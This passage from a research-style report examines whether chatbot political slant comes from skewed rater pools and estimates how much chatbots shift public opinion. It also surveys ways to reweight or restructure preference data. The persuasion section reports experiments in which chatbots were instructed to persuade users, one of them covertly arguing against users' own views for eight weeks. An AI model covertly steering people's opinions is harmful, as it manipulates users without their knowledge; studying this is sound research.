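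| Answer | Approval, conservative side | Approval, liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, one paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

These figures show how skewed a rater pool would have to be before it rewarded slant. If liberals make up a share $a$ of the pool, GPT's default answers get an average approval of $0.60 + 0.12a$, and its balanced answers get $0.68 + 0.01a$. The default answers come out ahead only when

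$$a > \frac{0.08}{0.11} \approx 73\%$$

By the same method, the one-sided conservative answers beat the balanced ones only if liberals make up less than 22% of the pool. Between the two thresholds, the balanced answers have the highest average approval of all eight kinds.

People's positions on an issue don't always match their party's, but the Democratic shares calculated earlier, 50.5% of all users and 54.6% of frequent users at work, are far below 73%. If companies trained only on their users' approval, GPT's answers should be more balanced than they are.

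Some issues are harder than the averages suggest. On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 points lower for balanced answers than for answers that took their side. Raters also can't choose a balanced answer unless they see one. Suppose they see only two answers, one from each side, and 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans choose the liberal one. With the training formula used earlier and a penalty strength $\beta$ of 0.1, the chatbot would give the liberal answer 53% of the time if the pool were 50.5% Democratic, and 75% of the time if it were 54.6% Democratic. A small party skew could therefore slant the chatbot's answers substantially, but mainly if the company never offers raters a fair summary of both sides.

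### Rival causes

The rater pool is one of at least five possible causes of political slant. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change one and hold the others fixed.

| Possible cause | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Pretrain models on text with different political mixes, then give them identical further training |
| Rater pool | Have different groups rate the same answers, then train copies of one model on each group's ratings |
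| Written guidelines | Keep the same raters and change their instructions |
| AI feedback | Keep the same written principles and change the model that applies them |
| Training for truthfulness | Reward correct answers to non-political questions, then measure slant |

Ali and colleagues trained separate models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, which is close to the rater-pool experiment, but they measured toxicity and emotional awareness rather than political slant.

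Santurkar and colleagues (2023) found that models fresh from pretraining tended to lean right and moved left after further training. The trained models' opinions were closer to those of educated liberals than to those of the general public. Because the further training included human feedback, people suspected early on that the raters had contributed to the shift.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) showed in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* that a reward model can lean left without being trained on preference ratings. They first took three public reward models trained on human preferences and had them score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. They then trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing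 the few examples that touched on politics. Left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of 12 cases, though right-leaning ones scored higher on taxation.

This doesn't mean that the truth leans left. Differences in writing style probably explain the result for one of the four sets of facts. GPT-3.5, which wrote the political statements, may also have made the left-leaning ones sound more plausible. The new reward models were built on Pythia, a family of models pretrained on a text collection called the Pile, so they could have picked up a lean from that text.

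Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, found that left-leaning documents in the Pile outnumber right-leaning ones by 2.55 to 1. In the other pretraining collections they examined, the ratio ranged from 1.66 to 2.27. It was higher in the data for the later training of OLMo 3, an open model, at 6.28 for the example answers and 4.46 for the preference data. Across eight policy issues, the positions in a model's training data correlated strongly with those in its answers (0.88 on average). OLMo 3 already leaned left before its later training.

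A correlation across eight issues can't prove that the text caused the lean, but the lean appeared before raters gave any feedback, so they are unlikely to have caused all of it. The result also conflicts with that of Santurkar and colleagues, who tested older models and found that they leaned right at this stage. Models fresh from pretraining answer questionnaires so erratically that neither finding is very reliable.

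Later training clearly can create a political preference. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) asked seven models, before and after this training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in invented disputes. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 went from roughly neutral on China to favouring it by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven models, the view of China shifted in the direction one would guess from the developer's home country. A split that lopsided would happen by chance about one time in eight, so the general pattern is less certain than the Qwen result. The paper's title attributes the preference to people, but Bladon and Bent compared only the start and end of later training, so they can't say whether it came from raters, company instructions, example answers or AI feedback.

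Bias can also grow at a stage that uses no human ratings. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), a measure of total bias rose from 35.8% after training on example answers to 46.2% after preference training, then to 51.5% after training on tasks that a program can check. The measure isn't specifically political, so political slant may behave differently.

There is less evidence about AI feedback. Hall found that language models often disagree with people about which answers are slanted. A company that uses a model to judge neutrality could therefore train a political slant into its chatbot without detecting it.

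### What the reward models reward

Elle compared 60 groups of people with seven public reward models on 493 survey questions. The models' answers were closest to those of Southerners and less educated people. People earning under $30,000 were also among the closest matches, and people with more extreme political views were among the worst. If young, educated users passed their opinions on to chatbots, reward models should match those users best instead. The order of the income groups was almost the same from one reward model to the next (a correlation of 0.91), but the order of the education groups varied more (0.42), so the finding about education is less certain.

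The method may explain part of this pattern. Elle converted each reward model's scores into percentages before comparing them with people's answers. If a reward model barely distinguishes between two answers, its percentages will be near 50–50. They will be closer to those of a group split 55–45 than to those of a group split 80–20, even if the model has no political leaning. Groups with strong, uniform opinions would then match the model poorly, whatever those opinions were.

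Two of Elle's reward models, UltraRM and one from OpenAssistant, were also among the three that Fulay and colleagues found to lean left. These two score liberal statements higher, yet belong to a set that matches poorer Americans better than richer ones. Neither result supports the idea that the heaviest users' opinions pass directly into the model.

### Grok and deliberate design

Grok shows that a company can deliberately change a chatbot's politics faster than its user base could change. In July 2025 an X user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it named misinformation and disinformation. Elon Musk, who controls Grok's maker, xAI, called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day a new version named low birth rates instead. Brookings also cites a New York Times comparison of the May and July versions, which found that more than half of Grok's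 answers had moved to the right.

The changes seem to have been uneven. In the Post's test, Grok gave a purely right-leaning answer on transgender rights, which matched Musk's public views, but it gave only left-leaning arguments on many other topics. Stray and colleagues found that both sides approved of Grok almost equally, but partly because its answers pleased liberals on abortion and conservatives on deportation. The Decoder suggests that Grok learned from much the same data as other chatbots, or even from their answers, which would explain why its left lean keeps coming back on topics where nobody has intervened.

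Gab's Arya was the most conservative chatbot in the Brookings test, yet in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. Perhaps Gab relies on hidden instructions to make Arya conservative, and the Post's instructions replaced them. If so, the underlying model leans left like the others.

### Whether slant drives people away

Even if user skew didn't create the slant, it could make it worse. The feedback-loop argument is that people who dislike a chatbot's slant stop using it, so the ratings come from those who stay. Training on those ratings then moves the chatbot closer to their taste, which drives more people away.

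Republicans do see more slant in chatbots than Democrats do, as the argument assumes, and Brookings warns that politicised chatbots could put people off AI. But more than three years after ChatGPT came out, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to use chatbots. The ratio between the parties' rates of frequent use at work has been falling, but the loop predicts that it should rise. Republicans have also come to trust most AI companies more than Democrats do.

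Republicans may keep using chatbots because they rarely see the slant. Most people don't use them mainly for politics, and Törnberg and Schimmel's experiment suggests that chatbots give more conservative answers to users who mention being conservative.

The later steps of the loop are doubtful too. If Republicans became half as likely as Democrats to use a chatbot, Democrats would make up two-thirds of its users. That is still below the 73% at which GPT's default answers would start to get higher average approval than balanced ones.

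Equal rates of use don't rule out a weaker version of the loop. Republicans might use chatbots even more if they saw no slant, or they might keep using them but stop rating the answers. They might also move from one brand to another, which would leave national totals unchanged but narrow the feedback each company gets. A survey could test this by asking the same people every few months which chatbots they use, whether they rate the answers, and why they switched if they did.

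## Estimating the political influence of uneven use

A chatbot's political slant matters only if people ask it about politics and its answers change their minds. Chatbots may shift the opinions of the young more than those of the old, because the young use them more. Heavy users may also influence chatbots' answers through their ratings, and so change what everyone else reads. Researchers have run many experiments on how chatbots influence users, but have hardly studied how heavy users influence a chatbot's politics.

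A rough estimate of chatbots' influence on a group of people is the product of three numbers:

$$\text{shift in opinion} = E \times d \times s$$

Here $E$ is the share of the group that gets political answers from chatbots. The effect $d$ is how far opinion among those people would move, in percentage points, if every answer argued for the same side. The net lean $s$ is the share of answers that argue only for the left minus the share that argue only for the right. If those shares are 30% and 10%, $s$ is 0.2. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates receiving a message from accepting it.

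### How many people ask chatbots about politics

In mid-October 2026, Pew asked 5,273 American adults whether they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% were. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) adds that the figure was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among older adults. Most of that gap exists because younger adults use chatbots more in general. Based on the rates of chatbot use Pew found in February, roughly 17% of users under 50 and 12% of older users were asking about the elections.

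Most of the people who asked wanted facts. About three-quarters looked for candidates' positions, and 71% checked claims they had come across elsewhere. But 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

Republicans and Democrats seem about equally likely to ask chatbots about candidates. In May 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 1,892 registered voters which sources they expected to use to learn about candidates. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports that 15% were at least somewhat likely to use a chatbot, including 17% of those planning to vote Republican and 15% of those planning to vote Democratic. In a poll of this size, that two-point difference could be due to chance. The differences were larger by age (21% of voters under 35, 8% of those over 65) and race (21% of voters of colour, 12% of white voters).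 The poll recruited people through online ads and text messages and asked about intentions, so its total is unsurprisingly higher than Pew's.

Broader questions produce very different totals. In August 2025, 9% of adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, and another 16% did so rarely, according to Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), a March poll of 1,000 adults, 56% said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves 44% who do. That is hard to believe, since only 49% of adults told Pew a month earlier that they use chatbots at all, and nine in ten of those users would have to be asking about politics. Still, 44% is useful as a generous upper limit.

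Judging by chatbot logs, political conversations are rare. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses data that Anthropic released on conversations from April and May 2026. Politics and public records made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, about the same as home furnishing. Someone with typical interests who had ten conversations a week would talk to Claude about politics once every 20 weeks. Only 3% of the political conversations, or about one in every 6,700 conversations of any kind, ended in advice or a recommendation.

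That 3% is compatible with Pew's finding that 40% of election users wanted help choosing, because Pew counted people who had sought such help at any point, and chatbots often respond with a comparison instead of a recommendation. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter, Adam Johnson, who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. It said it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. Anyone classifying the logs would probably count much of that conversation as analysis.

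Elections increase interest in politics among chatbot users. Free Systems compared Claude conversations in eight states that held primaries in May with those in 22 states that voted later. The primaries raised the share of conversations about politics by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20%. Only two of 210 topics grew more than politics did in the May-primary states relative to the others, so the increase is probably not due to chance. However, Claude's users are a small and unusual part of the public, and the data don't show what people asked ChatGPT in October.

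Political use is harder to estimate outside the United States. Badouard (2026) writes in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter* that millions of people in France, which has a presidential campaign coming up, consult chatbots every day for everything from work to their private lives. Microsoft estimates that 47.8% of working-age people in France use generative AI. If they ask about elections as often as American users, 15% of whom did so in October, roughly 7% of that working-age population would be asking chatbots about elections.

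All these figures exclude the AI summaries that appear above search results. In the Change Research poll, 62% of voters expected to use Google to learn about candidates, but nobody seems to know how many of their searches would produce a summary.

### How far a conversation moves opinion

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports the experiment closest to ordinary use. It randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a question with two options, compared with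 21 points for the single open conversation.

Perhaps people don't take in arguments that come up in passing, or perhaps the policy came up too rarely to matter. Either way, persuasion was much harder for the covert chatbot than for a persuader whose listener has chosen to discuss the issue.

Preferences between candidates also move less than opinions on a single policy. For a study in *Nature*, more than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. According to AEI's *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris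 supporters a little over two points. Effects were larger in Canada and Poland before their 2025 elections. About a third of the shift remained in a follow-up weeks later, according to PsyPost.

A 3.9-point shift on this scale doesn't mean that 3.9% of voters changed sides, because someone who moves from 10 to 14 out of 100 still strongly prefers Trump.

British experiments found larger immediate effects on policy opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), models argued for a set position on British political issues. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, puts the average shift at about 10 points on a 100-point scale, among more than 42,000 people. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o, or around four points, remained.

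All of these persuaders had instructions to take a side, while an ordinary chatbot only leans towards one. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested both. Models told to argue for a side clearly moved people towards it, but models left to their natural slant had no measurable effect. The researchers had decided in advance how small an effect would still matter, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out one of that size.

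*The AI's Poker Face* (2026) gives some reason for caution about that result. In its spoken conversations, even a chatbot not instructed to argue for a side shifted people's opinions compared with a control group, especially those of people who had initially disagreed with it. So a chatbot may have some effect without campaigning, at least when people talk to it at length about one issue.

### A low and a high estimate

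The low case combines Pew's 8% exposure, the one-point covert effect, and Gemini's net lean of 0.07 in the Washington Post's test. The high case combines Verasight's 44% exposure, the 21-point effect of open persuasion, and GPT-5.5's net lean of about 0.8 in the same test. The middle case uses the low case's exposure and effect with GPT-5.5's lean.

| Case | Exposed | Effect if all answers take one side | Net lean | Shift in the whole population |
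|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 1 point | 0.07 | 0.006 points |
| Low, with a strong lean | 8% | 1 point | 0.8 | 0.06 points |
| High | 44% | 21 points | 0.8 | 7.4 points |

In the low case, about 56 people in a million change their minds, and in the high case about 74,000 do. The effect per person contributes the most to this range because it differs by a factor of 21 between the two cases, compared with a factor of 11 for the lean and between five and six for exposure.

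The high case is not credible because it assumes that everyone who ever asks a chatbot about politics has the equivalent of a conversation with someone determined to persuade them. The middle row is a better guess for a chatbot with a strong lean, though it needs two corrections.

One reason to lower the estimate is that the covert chatbot argued against each person's own view, whereas a left-leaning answer can't convert someone who already agrees with it. If the public is evenly divided on an issue, it can convert at most half of people, which cuts the estimate from 0.06 points to 0.03.

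The other makes the estimate larger. The one-point effect appears to be an average over everyone who used the covert chatbot, including people who rarely or never raised the topic, so multiplying it by 8% may discount for low exposure twice. Applying it instead to the 49% of adults who use chatbots gives a shift of 0.39 points, or about 0.2 after halving. A reasonable range for a strongly left-leaning chatbot is therefore 0.03 to 0.2 points on one issue, which would matter only if opinion were almost evenly split.

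Uneven use hardly changes the estimated political influence. Before either correction, the one-point effect and a lean of 0.8 would shift opinion by 0.09 points among adults under 50 and 0.03 points among older adults. That would widen or narrow the gap between the two age groups by 0.06 points. The party difference in the Change Research poll would have an even smaller effect.

### Why ordinary use may differ from the experiments

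Researchers pay participants for their attention, which real campaigns can't easily do. *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, mentions that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk to an AI about politics. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that one midterm campaign sent chatbot messages to voters and got a response from 1.7% of them. Low response rates may be why chatbots haven't made campaigning much cheaper. Simon cites an estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

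But a voter who asks ChatGPT a question is already paying attention. Lack of interest doesn't make the answers less persuasive to people who ask. It only reduces how many people ask, and the exposure figure already accounts for that. Those who ask may even be easier to influence than participants in experiments, because people tend to look up things they haven't made up their minds about. Several voters told NPR that they use chatbots for minor races with little news coverage. A slanted answer about a county council candidate could have far more effect than one about Trump.

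Real users also tell chatbots about themselves. Johnson told ChatGPT that he usually votes Republican but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement. Rafael Batista, who studies AI's effects on society and behaviour at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a person's existing political leanings. If that happens to voters on both sides, it could harden their opinions without shifting the average opinion.

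Suspecting a chatbot of bias also makes it less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held on economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against their party made the conversation 28% less persuasive, and people who saw the warning argued back more. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to suspect ChatGPT of bias, so the people a left-leaning chatbot could convert may also be the most resistant.

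It is less clear how often a change of opinion leads to action. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI raised nearly three times as much real money for charity as professional canvassers did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour. In both studies, the AI was trying to persuade people. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Discussing the decision with either ChatGPT or another person didn't change how much they gave.

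Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results and finds none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans paid for about 90% of that, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is good evidence that the advertisements didn't transform the election, but very weak evidence about the effect of chatbots that people consult themselves. A left-leaning chatbot would have helped Democrats, and an effect as small as 0.2 points would be undetectable given a four-point polling error.

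### Heavy users' influence on other people's answers

For heavy users to influence other people's politics through a chatbot, their ratings would have to change its political answers, and those answers would have to change minds. There is little evidence for the first step. The GPT-4o update that drew on users' ratings produced flattery, not a political slant. Ali and colleagues trained models on liberals' or conservatives' ratings but didn't measure slant. No published study seems to have traced a commercial chatbot's political answers to its heaviest users.

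Slanted answers could instead come from the sources a company chooses, and Batista points out that companies don't disclose how they choose them. Anchor Change's *Voters Are Using AI to Fact Check* argues that contracts with news publishers, rules on copying web pages and licences for live data increasingly determine what people see when they ask civic questions. A heavy user's thumbs-up has no obvious effect on which newspapers a company licenses.

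Even if ratings had their full theoretical effect, public opinion would shift only slightly. In the earlier example where raters saw one liberal and one conservative answer, a pool that was 54.6% Democratic led the chatbot to give the liberal answer 75% of the time, a net lean of 0.5, compared with zero for an evenly divided pool. With 8% exposure and the one-point effect, public opinion would shift by 0.04 points. A pool that was 50.5% Democratic would shift it by 0.005 points. Also showing raters balanced answers would probably bring the shift close to zero.

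The much larger age skew could matter more on questions that divide the generations, such as how to pay for pensions. To test this, a company could run the rater-pool experiment with heavy and light users, then ask a representative sample of the public to judge both models' political answers.

### Who gains from better political information

A chatbot can also affect politics by helping some people more than others, even if its answers are balanced. In Pew's October survey, 40% of the people using chatbots for election information asked about registration, polling places or postal voting. These answers are politically neutral, but they can determine whether someone manages to vote.

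Younger people are the most likely to get this help. But only 9% of voters undecided about which party to support for Congress expected to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. They were also less likely than decided voters to use each of the other sources in the poll, so chatbots may mostly inform people who would have informed themselves anyway.

Experience with chatbots seems to increase the benefit. *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) tested a chatbot version of a voting advice application, a tool that helps people compare parties' positions with their own. Frequent chatbot users and people with positive attitudes towards AI reported learning more from it. People with fairly low confidence in their own political abilities were also more likely to report large gains than the most confident. A chatbot could therefore narrow the gap between more and less confident voters while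 widening the one between regular users and everyone else. However, the gains were self-reported, and enthusiasts may have rated their learning more generously.

The advantage of using a chatbot depends on the quality of its answers. *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, from the States United Democracy Center, reports that in tests, ChatGPT and Google's AI often gave incomplete answers to common voter questions and directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time. Someone who relies on such an answer may be worse informed than a non-adopter who calls the county election office.

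## Correcting a skewed preference dataset

A company has to decide whom its raters should represent before it can correct a skew among them. If a rater pool matched American chatbot users, its share of people over 65 would have to more than double to match the adult population.

### Choosing a target population

The simplest choice is current users. They read the answers, many of them pay for the service, and the company can check whether a change pleases them. But the chatbot then suits its existing users better and better and gives everyone else little reason to start using it. Zhou and colleagues compare this to seat belts, which manufacturers tested mainly on male bodies and which still protect women less well than men.

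They would rather include possible users, since many of the non-adopters they interviewed wanted to learn. One objection is that people who have never used a chatbot can't know what they would like. PRISM-X, the follow-up study by Kirk and colleagues, offers some indirect evidence against this objection. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of its participants who had never used a chatbot fell from 19% to 2%, and the share who used one daily rose from 5% to 32%. Yet 92% still agreed with what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave. PRISM-X doesn't report this figure separately for the former non-users, and a written statement is vaguer than a choice between two answers.

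The case for asking citizens, not just users, is strongest on political questions, because a chatbot that describes candidates badly can affect an election and therefore people who never use it. But a company with users in nearly every country would have to decide which citizens to ask, and a panel of Americans has no obvious right to decide how a chatbot discusses Indian politics.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) goes further and counts everyone affected by a system as a stakeholder, including the people whose data it learns from. Someone whose job application is screened by a chatbot would count even if she has never used one. This seems the fairest of the four principles and the hardest to apply, because nobody has a list of the people affected to sample from.

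### When expertise matters more

Some judgements, such as whether a medical answer is true, need experts rather than a representative sample of users. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that users sometimes picked the answer with more errors, although truthfulness was the quality they most often asked for. Correcting the age mix of these users would make the data more representative without removing such mistakes.

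Coyne therefore recommends choosing raters separately for each kind of judgement:

| Judgement | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant expertise |
| Offensiveness | Is it offensive to repeat words from a popular song? | People who represent the community or know its standards |
| Political controversy | Should the chatbot say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | A representative panel with real authority |
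| Style | Should the tone be excited or neutral? | The company, perhaps with evidence of what customers like |

The question in the election example has a correct answer, but Coyne argues that declining to give it is a political choice, which a few designers shouldn't make alone. The last row is more debatable. Coyne argues that companies may choose the style because they own their products and have a reputation to protect. That is reasonable for a product with many competitors, but tone and length are also where a skewed pool is likely to have the most effect.

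A single answer usually involves several of these judgements. Doctors could rate whether medical advice is correct while patients rate whether they can follow it. The company would then have to decide how much each rating counts, a question Coyne leaves open.

Even where representation matters, matching the population exactly can be the wrong aim. A group that makes up 1% of the population would get only one or two seats on a panel of 145. To find out what harms that group, a company should recruit far more people from it than its share of the population, then give each of them less weight when calculating an average for everyone.

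### Recruiting by quota and recording traits

A quota sets how many people a company will recruit from each group. It is the most direct correction because it brings in people who would otherwise be missing. A company would probably have to recruit by post or telephone to fill a quota for non-adopters, who are scarce on crowdwork sites.

Quotas on single traits can leave gaps in combinations of traits. Suppose a panel of 100 must have 50 women and 20 people over 65. Fifty younger women, 30 younger men and 20 older men would meet both quotas, but the panel would include no older women.

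The company also has to record each rater's traits. Otherwise nobody can later check the mix of raters or correct it for a different population. Some traits need updating, since a PRISM rater recorded as a non-user in 2023 had very likely become a user by 2025.

If a company recruits a cross-section of the public as raters and then tells them to apply company policy, their backgrounds will affect their ratings much less. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues instead told raters to rely only on their own opinions and preferences.

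Sana and colleagues tested quotas on the original PRISM data. They drew a panel of 145 from the 1,394 raters, using the kind of lottery that selects members of citizens' assemblies. The panel had to match American adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, with each group's share of the panel within a tenth of its share of the population. A larger panel couldn't meet all the quotas, so nine in ten raters went unused. They then trained one copy of a small Llama model on the panel's choices, a second on all raters' choices, and a third on all raters' choices weighted by each rater's chance of being selected for the panel.

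GPT-5.2 judged which model's answers best followed 75 rules for AI behaviour that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The panel's model beat the model trained on everybody in 61.8% of comparisons, and the weighted model did so in 52.0%.

The panel's larger lead may not come entirely from better representation. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, training on a panel has the same objective as training on the weighted data, so the two methods should do about equally well if representation explained the whole gain. Some of the panel's lead may come from the luck of a single draw, or from going over its small dataset about 20 times, compared with twice for the full one. However, the panel's model stayed ahead when the researchers shortened its training. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States, so the panel matched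 the American public on seven traits but consisted mostly of people elsewhere. The weighted model's two-point advantage over a coin toss is probably a better estimate of how much representation helped.

### What weighting costs

To weight raters in training, the company multiplies the penalty for mispredicting a rater's choice by that rater's weight. Sana and colleagues also divided each rater's influence by the number of comparisons that person had made, so prolific raters didn't count more than others.

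Each group's weight is its target share divided by its share of the pool. Suppose 1,000 raters include 700 younger and 300 older people, and the target is half and half. Each younger rater gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each older rater gets 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. The formula for effective sample size that Epoch AI uses for its polls then simplifies to

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{\dfrac{t_1^2}{s_1} + \dfrac{t_2^2}{s_2}}$$

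where $n$ is the number of raters, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the groups' shares of the pool, and $t_1$ and $t_2$ are their target shares. Here it gives

$$\frac{1000}{\dfrac{0.25}{0.7} + \dfrac{0.25}{0.3}} = 840$$

so the weighted pool is about as informative as 840 raters who count equally. With 950 younger and 50 older raters, the result is only 190:

| Raters in each group | Weight of each rater | Effective sample size | Raters left if the company discards the surplus |
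|---|---|---|---|
| 700 and 300 | 0.71 and 1.67 | 840 | 600 |
| 950 and 50 | 0.53 and 10 | 190 | 100 |

Weighting reduces precision only slightly when the skew is mild. When the skew is severe, as it is for non-adopters on crowdwork sites, one person in the small group counts as much as 19 in the large one, and the margin of error on an even split rises from about three points to seven. Still, weighting loses less information than discarding ratings until the groups are equal.

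When the small group's members are typical of their group, weighting can make a large difference. In the earlier example of two groups with opposite tastes, it would reduce how often the chatbot gives answer X from 99% to 27%, the figure for an even pool.

### Why weighting can't replace missing people

Weighting can't correct for a group that has no members in the pool. A company could merge that group with a similar one, such as counting people over 80 with those in their seventies, but it would be assuming that the two groups want the same things.

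A pool can be just as misleading if its few non-adopters are unlike non-adopters in general. Suppose half of adults use chatbots, and 60% of users prefer short answers but only 30% of non-adopters do. Then 45% of all adults prefer short answers, and most prefer long ones. Now suppose the 50 non-adopters in an online pool are as comfortable with computers as the users are, and 60% of them prefer short answers. Weighting corrects the share of non-adopters in the pool, but the estimate is still that 60% of adults prefer short answers.

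A language model can play the people missing from a dataset, but it is a poor substitute for people whose tastes are unknown. Kirk and colleagues tested this with people whose preferences they could check. They gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and had it hold conversations in that person's role and rank four models. It picked the participant's real favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Reading the participant's actual conversations raised this to 40%. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulation did get the overall order of the four models right, so it may help with broad comparisons.

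### Modelling groups separately and combining them

Weighting still produces one reward model for everyone. A company can instead train a reward model for each group and combine the results later. This can change the outcome even if every group already has its correct share of the data.

Suppose group A is 80% of the population and 65% of its members prefer answer X to answer Y, while group B is the other 20% and only 5% of its members prefer X. If the company pools the comparisons, X wins 53% of them and gets the higher reward. If it trains separate models, X's reward minus Y's is 0.62 for group A and −2.94 for group B. The average, weighted by population, is

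$$0.8 \times 0.62 - 0.2 \times 2.94 \approx -0.09$$

and Y comes out slightly ahead. Group B's near-unanimity counts for more here than it does in a pooled vote. Whether it should is open to question, because a group can agree on something that none of its members cares much about.

Separate models also need enough data for each group. *PLURAL* (2026), a dataset of values from several countries, describes PRISM as too small to train country-specific models. *PLURAL* has about 18,000 examples each for India and Brazil.

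**Jury learning** models individuals instead of groups. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a system to predict how each person in a dataset would judge a new online comment. The user then chooses the makeup of a jury, for example six men and six women, with equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian members. The system repeatedly draws matching people from the dataset and predicts their votes, then reports the typical verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

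When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries to identify toxic comments, they gave non-White people 2.9 times their representation in the original dataset. The new juries changed 14% of the verdicts. Unlike with quotas, a company can change the mix after collecting the data. But the jurors still come from the original raters, and whoever chooses the jury has a great deal of power. The experiment also involved classifying comments, which is simpler than training a chatbot to write answers.

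**Max-min RLHF** trains the chatbot to raise the reward of whichever group of raters currently has the lowest reward. To form the groups, Chakraborty and colleagues start with several reward models and assign each rater to the model that best predicts that person's choices. They retrain each model on its own raters and repeat both steps until the assignments settle. Because the groups are based on choices, raters don't have to report their age or political party.

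They tested this on two groups of raters with conflicting tastes, both simulated by GPT-4. A standard reward model correctly predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time when the groups were equal in size. Its accuracy fell below chance when the first group was larger, to 49% when that group was twice as large and 42% when it was ten times as large.

The max-min chatbot beat the original model in 60% of comparisons when judged by the second group's preferences. Standard chatbots won 52% when trained on equal groups and 45% when trained on the ten-to-one mix. Results for the first group were about the same either way. The max-min chatbot seems to have learned from equal groups, so 52% is the fair comparison, and the eight-point lead is not very secure with only 50 test prompts. Real raters also rarely divide into two distinct groups.

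The principle can also make everyone else worse off. Suppose answer X gives 95% of people a satisfaction of 0.9 and the other 5% a satisfaction of 0.4, while answer Y gives everyone 0.5. Max-min training picks Y, and 95% of people lose 0.4 so that the other 5% can gain 0.1. The worst-off group is also hard to identify, because adding five points to every reward in one group's model changes none of its predictions but can change which group appears to need help. A company needs to measure each group's improvement from a common baseline, such as the starting model.

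### Training on the full spread of ratings

Another approach keeps the disagreement in the data. When several people compare the same two answers, many datasets record only the majority's choice. If six out of ten prefer the short answer, this turns a 60–40 split into 100–0. The true split implies a reward difference of about 0.4 under the Bradley-Terry formula, but training on the majority label pushes the difference up without limit.

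*Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes how to train an AI judge to predict the share of raters who prefer an answer, 60% in this case. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) has the reward model predict both an average and how widely opinions vary around it. Even these two numbers may be too simple a summary, because *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that when several people rated an answer from 0 to 4, their ratings often formed separate clusters or gathered at both ends of the scale. An average alone can't distinguish an answer that half the raters love and half hate from one that everybody finds passable.

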